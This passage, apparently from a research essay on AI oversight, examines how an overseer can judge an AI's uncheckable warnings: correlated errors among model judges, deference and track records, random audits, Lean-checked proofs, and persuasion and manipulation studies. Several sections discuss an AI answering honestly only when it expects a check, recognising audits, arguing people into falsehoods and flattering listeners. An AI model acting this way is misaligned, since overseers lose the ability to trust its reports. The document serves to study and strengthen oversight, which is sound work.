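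The assumption that errors are independent matters even more. Suppose two models learned about software flaws from the same database, which is right about 62.5% of the updates. Each model repeats the database's verdict, except for random slips on 10% of updates. The models agree on 82% of updates, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. That is how often each model matches the database, but each is right about only 60% of the updates.

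Adding more models that use the same database wouldn't expose the mistake, because their answers would fit the wrong solution equally well. If the models share an ability to predict human opinion, the method will measure that ability. Hui and Walter suggest that assuming independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their example used two skin tests, so it may have worked partly by luck.

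### How often models share errors

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the second, where questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

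When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because the mistakes they shared counted as correct. It underrated models more accurate than itself, so an overseer who grades a superhuman AI with a weaker model should expect to underrate the AI.

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Model judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's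 answers as correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked model judges which of two replies was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. They summarised the overlap in errors by an effective number of judges:

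effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much independent information as 3.5 judges.

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. When one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

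Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues showed that flipping up to 10% of the labels made little difference to the outcome for the small models. This result is less reassuring for judges who disagree with only 8% of the labels.

Combining different kinds of models can add independent information. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed group of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the added information didn't always make verdicts more accurate. On one dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

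Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one without the answer key.

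Unanimity doesn't rule out error either. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined 198 science questions and found four on which all the models in a panel gave the same wrong answer because they shared a convention or assumption. On one chemistry question, they all followed the convention of reporting enthalpy per mole. The rate is low, and the paper finds consensus useful overall, but no check based on agreement can detect those four errors.

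*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently make some of the same errors, so an overseer couldn't rely on low confidence as a warning. The sample was small, and flawed questions could explain some of the overlap.

Peer prediction doesn't solve this problem, because a shared misconception makes models' answers good predictors of each other. If every model believes in a flaw that doesn't exist, honest reports of that belief can score well. Using those reports as the reference answer could make a loss of accuracy look like a gain. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on a vote.

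## Trust based on questions that can be checked

An overseer who can't check whether this update has a flaw may have checked the AI's warnings about hundreds of other updates. If nearly all of those warnings were right, using the AI's credence as the reference answer looks much more reasonable. People trust doctors and engineers on similar grounds. Whether the comparison holds depends on what kind of trust a good record justifies, and on how far that trust should extend to questions outside the record.

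### When deference is rational

In 1988 Haim Gaifman gave a strict definition, under which you treat a source as an expert on a statement if you would adopt the source's credence in it as your own, whatever you learned that credence to be. An overseer whose credence was 0.30 and who treated the AI this way would move to 0.90 on learning that the AI's credence was 0.90, and to 0.05 on learning that it was 0.05.

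Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better* that this kind of principle fails for modest experts, who aren't certain their own credences deserve deference. Suppose you learn exactly what a modest expert's credences are. The expert isn't certain of those credences, so if you copied all the expert's opinions, you would become uncertain about what you just learned. A popular repair removes this contradiction, but it allows you to "defer" to someone you regard as an anti-expert.

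Their alternative is called Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t, it requires that

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

For a single statement, this has two consequences. If you learn only that the AI's credence is at least 0.75, yours should be at least 0.75. If you learn only that it is at most 0.20, yours should be at most 0.20. Suppose the AI has this record on 1,000 updates:

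| AI's credence in a flaw | Updates | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 700 | 72 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 98 | 98% |

An overseer who expects this pattern to continue can't treat the AI as an expert in Gaifman's sense, because a credence of 0.75 from the AI should move them only to 0.65. But the AI does meet the Total Trust condition for flaws. Of the 300 updates to which it gave a credence of at least 0.75, 228 (76%) were flawed, and the condition also holds at the other thresholds. An overseer who started at 0.30 and copied the AI's credence every time would cut their average squared error from 0.21 to 0.12. Correcting for the AI's miscalibration would reduce it only slightly more, to 0.11.

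According to *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023), you totally trust a source about some quantity exactly when you expect it to be at least as accurate as you are under every strictly proper score. The paper extends this to scores that cover all of the source's opinions at once. This equivalence describes what it is to trust the AI, but doesn't give the overseer a reason to trust it. The overseer still needs evidence that the AI's credences are at least as accurate as their own.

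### How a novice can choose an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other;
- whether further experts agree;
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

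Debate among AI models is a version of the first, and comparing several models' answers is a version of the second, with the weaknesses already described. Credentials require a qualified examiner, and there may be none for a superhuman AI's hardest questions. An overseer can know a good deal about the interests of the company that built the AI, but much less about what the AI is trying to do.

Track records look more promising. Goldman argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's current answer may still be able to judge past ones, because a statement that is beyond a novice at one time can be easy to check later. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse decades away, but anyone can check the prediction by watching the sky that day.

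*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that novices can reliably pick the right expert this way. It agrees with Goldman that they can't expect to do better by settling the issue themselves, since experts have a large advantage there. An overseer is better placed than most novices because they can ask the AI thousands of questions, more than any human expert would sit through, and keep every answer.

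Philosophers also disagree about what to do with your own reasons once you have found a better judge. On the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski has defended, an authority's belief replaces your own reasons instead of being added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues against applying this view to AI, and treats an AI's output as one consideration among others. A good argument for preemption is that if the AI has already taken your evidence into account, adding it again counts it twice. But an overseer may know something that the AI doesn't, such as that somebody gave it last month's version of the update, and an overseer who had set their own reasons aside would not use that information.

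### Forecasts and experiments

Forecasts are a convenient record because anyone can score them once the outcome is known, without following the reasoning behind them. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters. In the summer 2026 round, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a lead far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer 2026 round.

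Other comparisons show AI at about the level of the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

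The overseer can use experiments to choose the question instead of waiting for events. They could plant flaws in old updates and see which ones the AI finds, or run an attack that the AI predicts will work. The overseer knows the answers for planted flaws, but can only test the AI on flaws that some person knew how to make.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical answers can be extremely hard to find but easy to check, so in late 2026 AI models gained a track record on questions no human had been able to answer.

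One such question was how fast matrices, which are square tables of numbers, can be multiplied. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81 in 1969, and that by 2024 others had reduced this to about 2.371. The exponent can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries to write down, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls often hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" in that answer.

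They were wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method for matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4, and several researchers soon re-proved the result in different ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) added an explicit algorithm. On November 24 OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

#### What the overseer has to read

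OpenAI formalized the proof of the exponent in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Lean's check doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof or whether the AI is honest. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, describes an outside check of the 257,771-line formal proof. The auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through two separate checking programs, and found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

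People can know that the theorem is true without reading all those lines. According to Maier, the file stating the theorem is short and readable. It defines what qualifies as a program for multiplying matrices, counts each operation as one unit, and states that the exponent is 9/4.

The overseer still has to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, OpenAI's paper allows programs to use division, but the Lean version doesn't. Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed without changing the exponent over infinite fields, such as the real numbers.

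The comparison matters more if the overseer leaves it to AI. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long a standard logic problem must take to solve. An internal Claude model found the result, which also has a Lean proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Lean still guarantees the formal theorem, but someone who relied on the AI's comparison without reading the formal statement would be trusting the AI for that step.

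A similar approach could work for some software. The AI could supply a machine-checked proof that an update meets a written specification. The overseer would then have to judge whether the specification rules out the attacks they are worried about.

#### Scoring against expert opinion

Suppose an overseer had asked an AI about matrix multiplication before the proof came out. They shared the common view and had a credence of 0.80 that the exponent was 2. The AI, which had worked out the right answer, talked them down to 0.10. The verdict on its influence depends on the reference answer:

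| Reference answer | Value for "the exponent is 2" | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion, taken as settled | 1 | −0.77 |
| Expert opinion, as a credence | 0.80 | −0.49 |
| The proved answer | 0 | +0.63 |

An overseer who judged by expert opinion would have scored a large improvement as serious harm. If developers had also used these scores as rewards, they would have trained the AI to repeat the consensus.

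The same thing happened to two other beliefs in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The known algorithms took about n² and n³ steps, and the standard hypotheses were that no algorithm could use a meaningfully smaller power of n. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which presents and strengthens a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

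In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a draft from two years earlier that called the 3SUM, APSP and exponential time hypotheses widely believed. One reason he gave was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, though he noted that this wasn't mathematical evidence. Their failure reflects what people are able to find, so it is especially weak evidence that a system able to find more would also fail.

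These cases are famous because they were surprises, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. A fourth conjecture that Gasarch favoured, the unique games conjecture, turned out to be true. The experts may also have been nearly right about 3SUM, since an exponent of 1.9992 is barely below 2. Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that no algorithm gets below about n^1.5. An overseer who had asked whether 3SUM could be solved much faster than n^2 would still have no settled answer.

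### What an audit can establish

The overseer needs a random sample to estimate an error rate from the AI's record. Suppose the AI has given yes-or-no answers about 20,000 past updates. The overseer picks 300 at random, pays people to find the correct answer for each, and finds no errors. If the AI were wrong on 1% of the 20,000, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

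With no errors in n questions, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. With 300 questions, one error raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

An AI can have a low overall error rate and still have a poor hit rate. If only 3% of the updates are flawed, a sample of 300 contains about nine flawed ones. Even if the AI catches all nine, the overseer can conclude only that it misses fewer than about 28% of flaws. To measure the hit rate properly, the overseer should sample flawed updates separately, if they can identify enough of them.

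The accuracy test uses credences instead of plain answers, so the overseer should also check the AI's calibration. If the AI is well calibrated, about 270 of 300 randomly chosen statements to which it assigns a credence of 0.90 should be true, give or take about ten. Such a result would easily rule out a true rate of 55%, the level at which moving an overseer's credence from 0.30 to 0.80 stops being beneficial on average.

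These figures apply only to the population from which the overseer drew the sample. Suppose people can check 90% of the AI's answers and the audit covers only those. Even if the audit shows that at most 1% of the checkable answers are wrong, the overall error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 11%, because the remaining answers could all be correct or all be wrong. A larger audit of the checkable answers wouldn't narrow that range much.

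### Uncheckable questions may differ in kind

The audit can include an update only if people can find out whether it has a flaw, so a human simulator could pass. The AI's accuracy may be quite different on flaws that only it can detect.

Forecasting has the same problem. Alexander writes that, now that AI forecasters have matched the best people on traditional questions, researchers need to learn how that success declines on other types of question. One type is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody will ever observe the answer.

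The best reply is that a question can be hard to answer without being hard to check, so the overseer can collect questions that were beyond human ability when the AI answered them but became checkable later. The value of the matrix exponent is an example. An AI that only predicted what experts would conclude would probably have answered 2. A long record of correct answers to such questions would be much better evidence than a record on questions people could already answer, because it would count against the hypothesis that the AI is a human simulator.

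That record would still be mostly mathematical, and trust may not carry over completely even within mathematics. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error. He concludes that the formalized results deserve more weight than the rest. Aaronson's working assumption is that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary. That seems a sensible way to extend a good record to similar cases, since it allows for exceptions like the withdrawn manuscripts. Extending that trust to a security warning with no proof and no working attack would be a much bigger step.

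An overseer could measure how quickly the AI's accuracy falls as checking gets harder by comparing its accuracy on questions that took people an hour, a month and a year to settle. A steep fall would be a good reason to distrust the AI beyond that range. Steady accuracy would be encouraging, but accuracy could still drop where human checking fails, because a human simulator would start to go wrong there.

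*Evaluating expertise* suggests supplementing the record with a "clear box" assessment, which asks which properties make the expert accurate, whereas a "black box" assessment uses only past accuracy. It says that the clear box assessment helps to estimate how far expertise generalizes. If the AI finds known flaws by tracing how data moves through a program, and it found the disputed flaw the same way, the record is more relevant. But the overseer would need a way to establish how the AI found the disputed flaw without taking its word for it.

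### An AI may behave differently where nobody can check

Even if the checked and unchecked questions are alike, an AI could mislead an overseer by answering honestly whenever it expects a check and dishonestly otherwise. A perfect audit result would then show only that the AI is good at recognising audits. This concern is realistic because a Claude model's activations showed signs that it sometimes believed it was being tested.

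It helps to separate answers that nobody *has* checked from answers that nobody *can* check. If checking is possible but takes too much work to do for every answer, the overseer can collect all the AI's answers first and then choose 300 to check. When it answers, the AI can't know which questions will be checked, so it can't choose to be dishonest only on the others. The result of the audit then applies to all the answers, including the 19,700 that nobody checked.

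An audit can still miss occasional lies. An AI that lied about one update in a thousand would have a 74% chance of passing an audit of 300 updates. If it lied only about the updates that mattered most, the overseer would do better to check a larger share of those than to sample all updates equally.

Random sampling doesn't work for a question that nobody can check at any price. The overseer's best hope there is that the AI can't be sure the question will stay that way. Researchers might build a better tool next year, or a later AI might find a proof. Suppose there is a probability c that the truth will eventually come out, and that lying gains the AI g if it doesn't and costs it L if it does. Lying is a bad bet when

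L > g × (1 − c)/c

If c is 5%, the loss has to be more than 19 times the gain, and if c is 0.1%, more than 999 times. Storing every answer for later checking is an inexpensive way to raise c. But the argument doesn't cover sincere mistakes, and it applies only to an AI that cares about losses that may come years later, perhaps after its developers have replaced it.

### Delayed answers come after the decision

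A forecast that resolves in two years can't help an overseer who has to decide about the update today. The overseer has to rely on forecasts that have already resolved, and the AI now in use may be a different model from the one that made those forecasts.

AI forecasting shows how quickly a record can go out of date. Bots scored about 20 points behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points behind in spring 2026, so an overseer who relied on the 2025 score would have badly underestimated the newer bots. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and a year later he thought they were close. An old record could also lead an overseer to trust a newer model too much, if that model is less honest than its predecessor.

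The overseer can test a new model on old questions without waiting, if the answers weren't in its training data. They can also ask it many questions that resolve within days, then check whether it stays accurate on questions that take longer to resolve. For answers that are decades away, reciprocal scoring offers an incentive now, but it can punish a forecaster for knowing something nobody else knows.

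Sometimes it is better to change the decision so that the answer arrives in time. The overseer could install the update on ten spare machines, or delay it for a month while a second team looks for the flaw. If the AI has a good record on similar updates, a month's delay may be reasonable even though nobody can yet confirm its warning. How long the overseer should wait depends on what would be lost by waiting, which the accuracy test doesn't measure.

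## Judging how a belief changed instead of whether it became truer

An overseer who can't check an AI's warning and has records only for other kinds of question can still look at how the AI changed their mind. This would also help distinguish a sound analysis from an equally persuasive scare story, which the accuracy test doesn't do.

A good check would pass a true warning about the update, even if it sounds implausible because only the AI can see the flaw. It would also stop a false warning about a sound update, even if the AI argues for it calmly and from accurate facts.

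### Whether the method works equally well for falsehoods

If a way of arguing persuades people of false claims as often as true ones, being persuaded by it is no evidence that a claim is true. In terms of odds,

odds after being persuaded = odds before × (chance of persuasion if the claim is true / chance of persuasion if it is false)

When the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

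The chances depend partly on which side the AI chooses to argue. In the earlier example with known error rates, a bare warning justified a credence of 0.79. If the AI adds an argument that persuades the overseer 80% of the time whether or not the flaw exists, the persuaded overseer's credence should still be 0.79. If the AI had picked its side by tossing a coin, the overseer's credence should have stayed at 0.30, however convincing the argument was.

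#### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always promoting a falsehood.

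| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance, although the studies couldn't rule out a gap of about four points. The newer models differed in which they did better. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, mostly argued against theories it was instructed to promote, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

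An overseer who judged the process by how it felt would have preferred the misleading AI. In the first two studies, people who heard arguments for a theory rated them stronger and more informative than people who heard arguments against it rated theirs. Both groups thought the AI was about equally unbiased.

In the first study, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promoting a theory moved only 7% that far, an encouraging difference that the averages don't show. If an AI were equally likely to argue either side, a shift that large would mean a 70% chance that it had been debunking. A large shift is therefore some evidence that a belief moved toward the truth, though the average starting belief of 55 left slightly more room to fall than to rise.

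People were also more discriminating about what they would say in public. In the last study, debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in support of their theory by 23.9 percentage points, while none of the models increased it by more than 8.8 points when told to promote the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. That caution would probably also discourage people from repeating a true warning that sounds like a conspiracy theory, because the risk to their reputation would be the same.

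Jones and colleagues also found no general advantage for the truth in their reasoning puzzles. In the first experiment, participants adopted the adviser's answer to the last question 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant. Across all four experiments, truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. This suggests that the listener's own knowledge is what makes falsehoods less persuasive, and an overseer has little such knowledge on a question beyond human ability.

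#### Telling the AI to be accurate

The accuracy instruction in the table cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. The fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's claims as false when it argued for a theory, down from 22.8% without the instruction. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

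When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could choose suggestive facts, leave out context and combine true statements to imply something false. Fact-checking every sentence would not stop an AI from arguing this way that a nonexistent flaw is real.

The instruction worked because GPT-4o could tell which claims were likely to be false and mostly followed the instruction. When only the AI can tell whether the update has a flaw, the overseer has to trust it both to judge correctly and to follow the instruction. In the first study, a second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims brought belief 5.8 points below where it had started, but a correction like this also requires somebody to know which claims to rebut.

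#### Running the check without an answer key

An overseer can run part of the symmetry check on the disputed question itself. They could have the AI argue to one group of engineers that the update has a flaw, and to a similar group that it has none. One of these claims must be false, so if both groups move equally far towards the claim they hear, the overseer knows that the AI argues as persuasively for the false claim as for the true one on this question.

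An unequal result is harder to interpret, because the more persuasive side may be the one that fits what people already think. Before the proof about matrix multiplication, an AI would probably have found it easier to convince mathematicians of the wrong exponent than the right one. So the check can show that a method of persuasion works equally well for falsehoods, but it can't show which side is true without further evidence that these listeners are easier to persuade of the truth.

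The check gives a true warning no credit if the AI delivers it by a method that would work equally well for a false one. The AI can avoid this by using a method that works only for true warnings, such as producing a working attack.

### Comparison with human deliberation

An overseer could test the AI's method indirectly, by comparing its effects with those of a process they already trust, such as a deliberative poll. The poll's organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the same people again.

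*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls from the United States as a standard for AI influence. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as voting reform, taxes, energy and chatbot behaviour. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a topic and one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

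Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Across proposals, average shifts after the AI conversations tended to go the same way as the shifts in the polls (p = 0.02 for politics and 0.01 for chatbots). The travel conversations showed no such association. These p-values mean the link is unlikely to be chance, but they don't show that it is strong.

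Deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do, though they didn't test this.

The benchmark, though described as procedural, compares the outcomes of two processes, not how the AI conversations work. Two processes can shift opinion in the same direction for different reasons. Many of the proposals also depend partly on values, so agreement with a deliberative poll may be a sign of legitimate influence without being a sign of truth.

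An AI scores badly on this comparison when it convinces people of a surprising truth that only it knows. Suppose a panel of engineers deliberates about the update, cannot find a flaw, and lowers its average credence that there is one from 0.30 to 0.20. The AI's true warning raises the overseer's credence to 0.80. Hewitt and colleagues write that a model might rightly move people in the opposite direction from a poll, and they recommend investigating large differences one by one instead of penalising them automatically.

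A fair-looking argument for a falsehood passes the benchmark if it would also have convinced the panel. The benchmark is more useful for detecting influence that serves somebody's interests, such as when a model shifts people towards policies that benefit its developer but deliberation does not shift them that way.

### Conclusions that few other futures would reach

In the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues propose another comparison, between what a person concluded and what the same person would have concluded if things had gone slightly differently. They intend it for manipulation so subtle that honest answers to ordinary questions wouldn't reveal it.

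In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, after careful thought, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing in their reasoning looks wrong. But before watching, they would have had no strong preference about which of many advertisements to see, and after almost any of the others, they would have disliked the idea of a life spent on paperclips. The viewer therefore has a reason to distrust the conclusion even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

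The check assumes that manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it. Suppose the AI could give the overseer any of 1,000 briefings about the update that all look equally good beforehand. The overseer's belief would stay near 0.30 after 990 of them and rise to 0.80 after the other ten. If the AI delivers one of those ten, the overseer should be suspicious.

But the numbers would look the same if the flaw were real and only those ten briefings contained the decisive step. Christiano and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which people stay sane only in air of a certain composition and slowly go mad in most other air without anyone noticing. Sanity is then the unusual outcome across possible atmospheres, so the check would count madness as the normal result of careful thought.

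Their remedy is to favour the usual outcome unless there is a good reason not to, such as that one atmosphere is closest to the conditions in which humans evolved. An overseer could make a similar exception by deciding in advance that a briefing with a detailed trace of the flaw is better than one without. The 1,000 briefings would then no longer look equally good. But if nobody can tell a real trace from a convincing fake, the exception favours briefings with either.

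The check also misses falsehoods that don't depend on a rare choice of words. An AI that mistakenly believes a flaw exists might lead the overseer to 0.80 with almost any briefing, so the conclusion wouldn't look unusual.

Someone also has to work out what the overseer would have believed after briefings they never heard. The overseer could try a few of those briefings on similar people. Christiano and colleagues would instead ask the AI, though they say it is unclear whether anyone could get honest answers about hypothetical futures. They call the approach their best current guess, and they designed it mainly to protect people's values over years, not to judge a single factual belief.

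The proposal also guards against an AI that makes people easy to please. People in one possible future would judge a different future, so an AI couldn't improve its rating by manipulating the people who live with the result. In the software update case, a separate judge who never heard the AI's argument would serve the same purpose.

### Reading the intended effect first

An overseer could also have a separate model read an argument first and summarise the change in belief it seems designed to produce, then decide whether to hear the argument. This assumes that reading about an argument's effect changes people's beliefs less than hearing the argument does. That is plausible, since reading that a speech won over a crowd is less moving than hearing the speech.

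For the update, the summary might read, "This argument is meant to convince you that the update has a flaw and that the supplier is dishonest." That would alert the overseer to the argument's side effect on their view of the supplier.

The summary is much less useful for judging whether the flaw exists, because a true warning and a false one would have the same summary. An overseer who declined to hear any argument for something they thought unlikely would never learn a surprising truth. If they instead agreed to hear any argument with a reasonable-sounding aim, they would also hear the calm argument for a non-existent flaw.

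Summaries don't remove the AI's influence either. "The AI wants you to believe there is a flaw" is still a short warning, and an overseer who trusts the AI might become more confident that the flaw exists after reading it. The AI might also learn to write arguments whose real effect the summarising model overlooks.

### Counting manipulative tactics

A more direct check looks for manipulative tactics in the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured these tactics separately from their effects. It involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Some participants read cards that favoured one side, and others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version but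 not in the other, where they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

The researchers measured the process by having an AI judge search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they hadn't. They measured the outcome by recording whether people's beliefs moved in the intended direction and whether people would act on those beliefs, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

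The first version used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies as the second, but their effects on beliefs or actions in public policy did not differ significantly. In finance and health, asking for manipulation did increase some kinds of belief change. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations where the model disparaged other people or groups. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made.

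The number of tactics used therefore poorly predicts how far beliefs will move, and even knowing how far they moved wouldn't show whether they became more accurate. The study couldn't measure accuracy because the investment funds and health supplements were fictitious and the policies were matters of opinion.

A true warning about a serious flaw could easily fail a check for tactics, since it may be frightening and urgent for good reason. The judge is supposed to count only *false* urgency, but nobody can tell whether the urgency is false without knowing whether the flaw exists. The calm argument for a non-existent flaw passes because it contains none of the eight tactics. A fixed list can also omit effective tactics. Jones and colleagues found that flattery, which isn't one of the eight, was the tactic most associated with success in their experiments.

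Tactics are still worth checking for. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it is an attempt to get around a person's ability to reason. An overseer could forbid scare stories on those grounds even when the flaw is real, but that decision wouldn't depend on whether the stories made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

### What the checks assume about truth

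An overseer who treats a passed check as a sign of accuracy has to assume that fair processes usually lead to true beliefs. They might assume that citizens who deliberate tend to get closer to the facts, or that most briefings judged good beforehand are not misleading. These assumptions are reasonable for many ordinary questions, and researchers can test them on questions with known answers.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 conversations with an AI on such questions make people's beliefs more accurate and 400 make them less accurate. If a process check passes 90% of the improvements and 30% of the losses, then 540 of the 660 conversations that pass, or 82%, are improvements, so the check would be well worth using.

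Suppose that on questions only the AI can answer, the AI is so good at making fair-looking arguments that 90% of the losses pass too. Of the 900 conversations that pass, 540 are improvements, which is 60%, the same share as before the check. The overseer would see 900 conversations pass instead of 660, and could easily take this as a sign that the AI had become more trustworthy.
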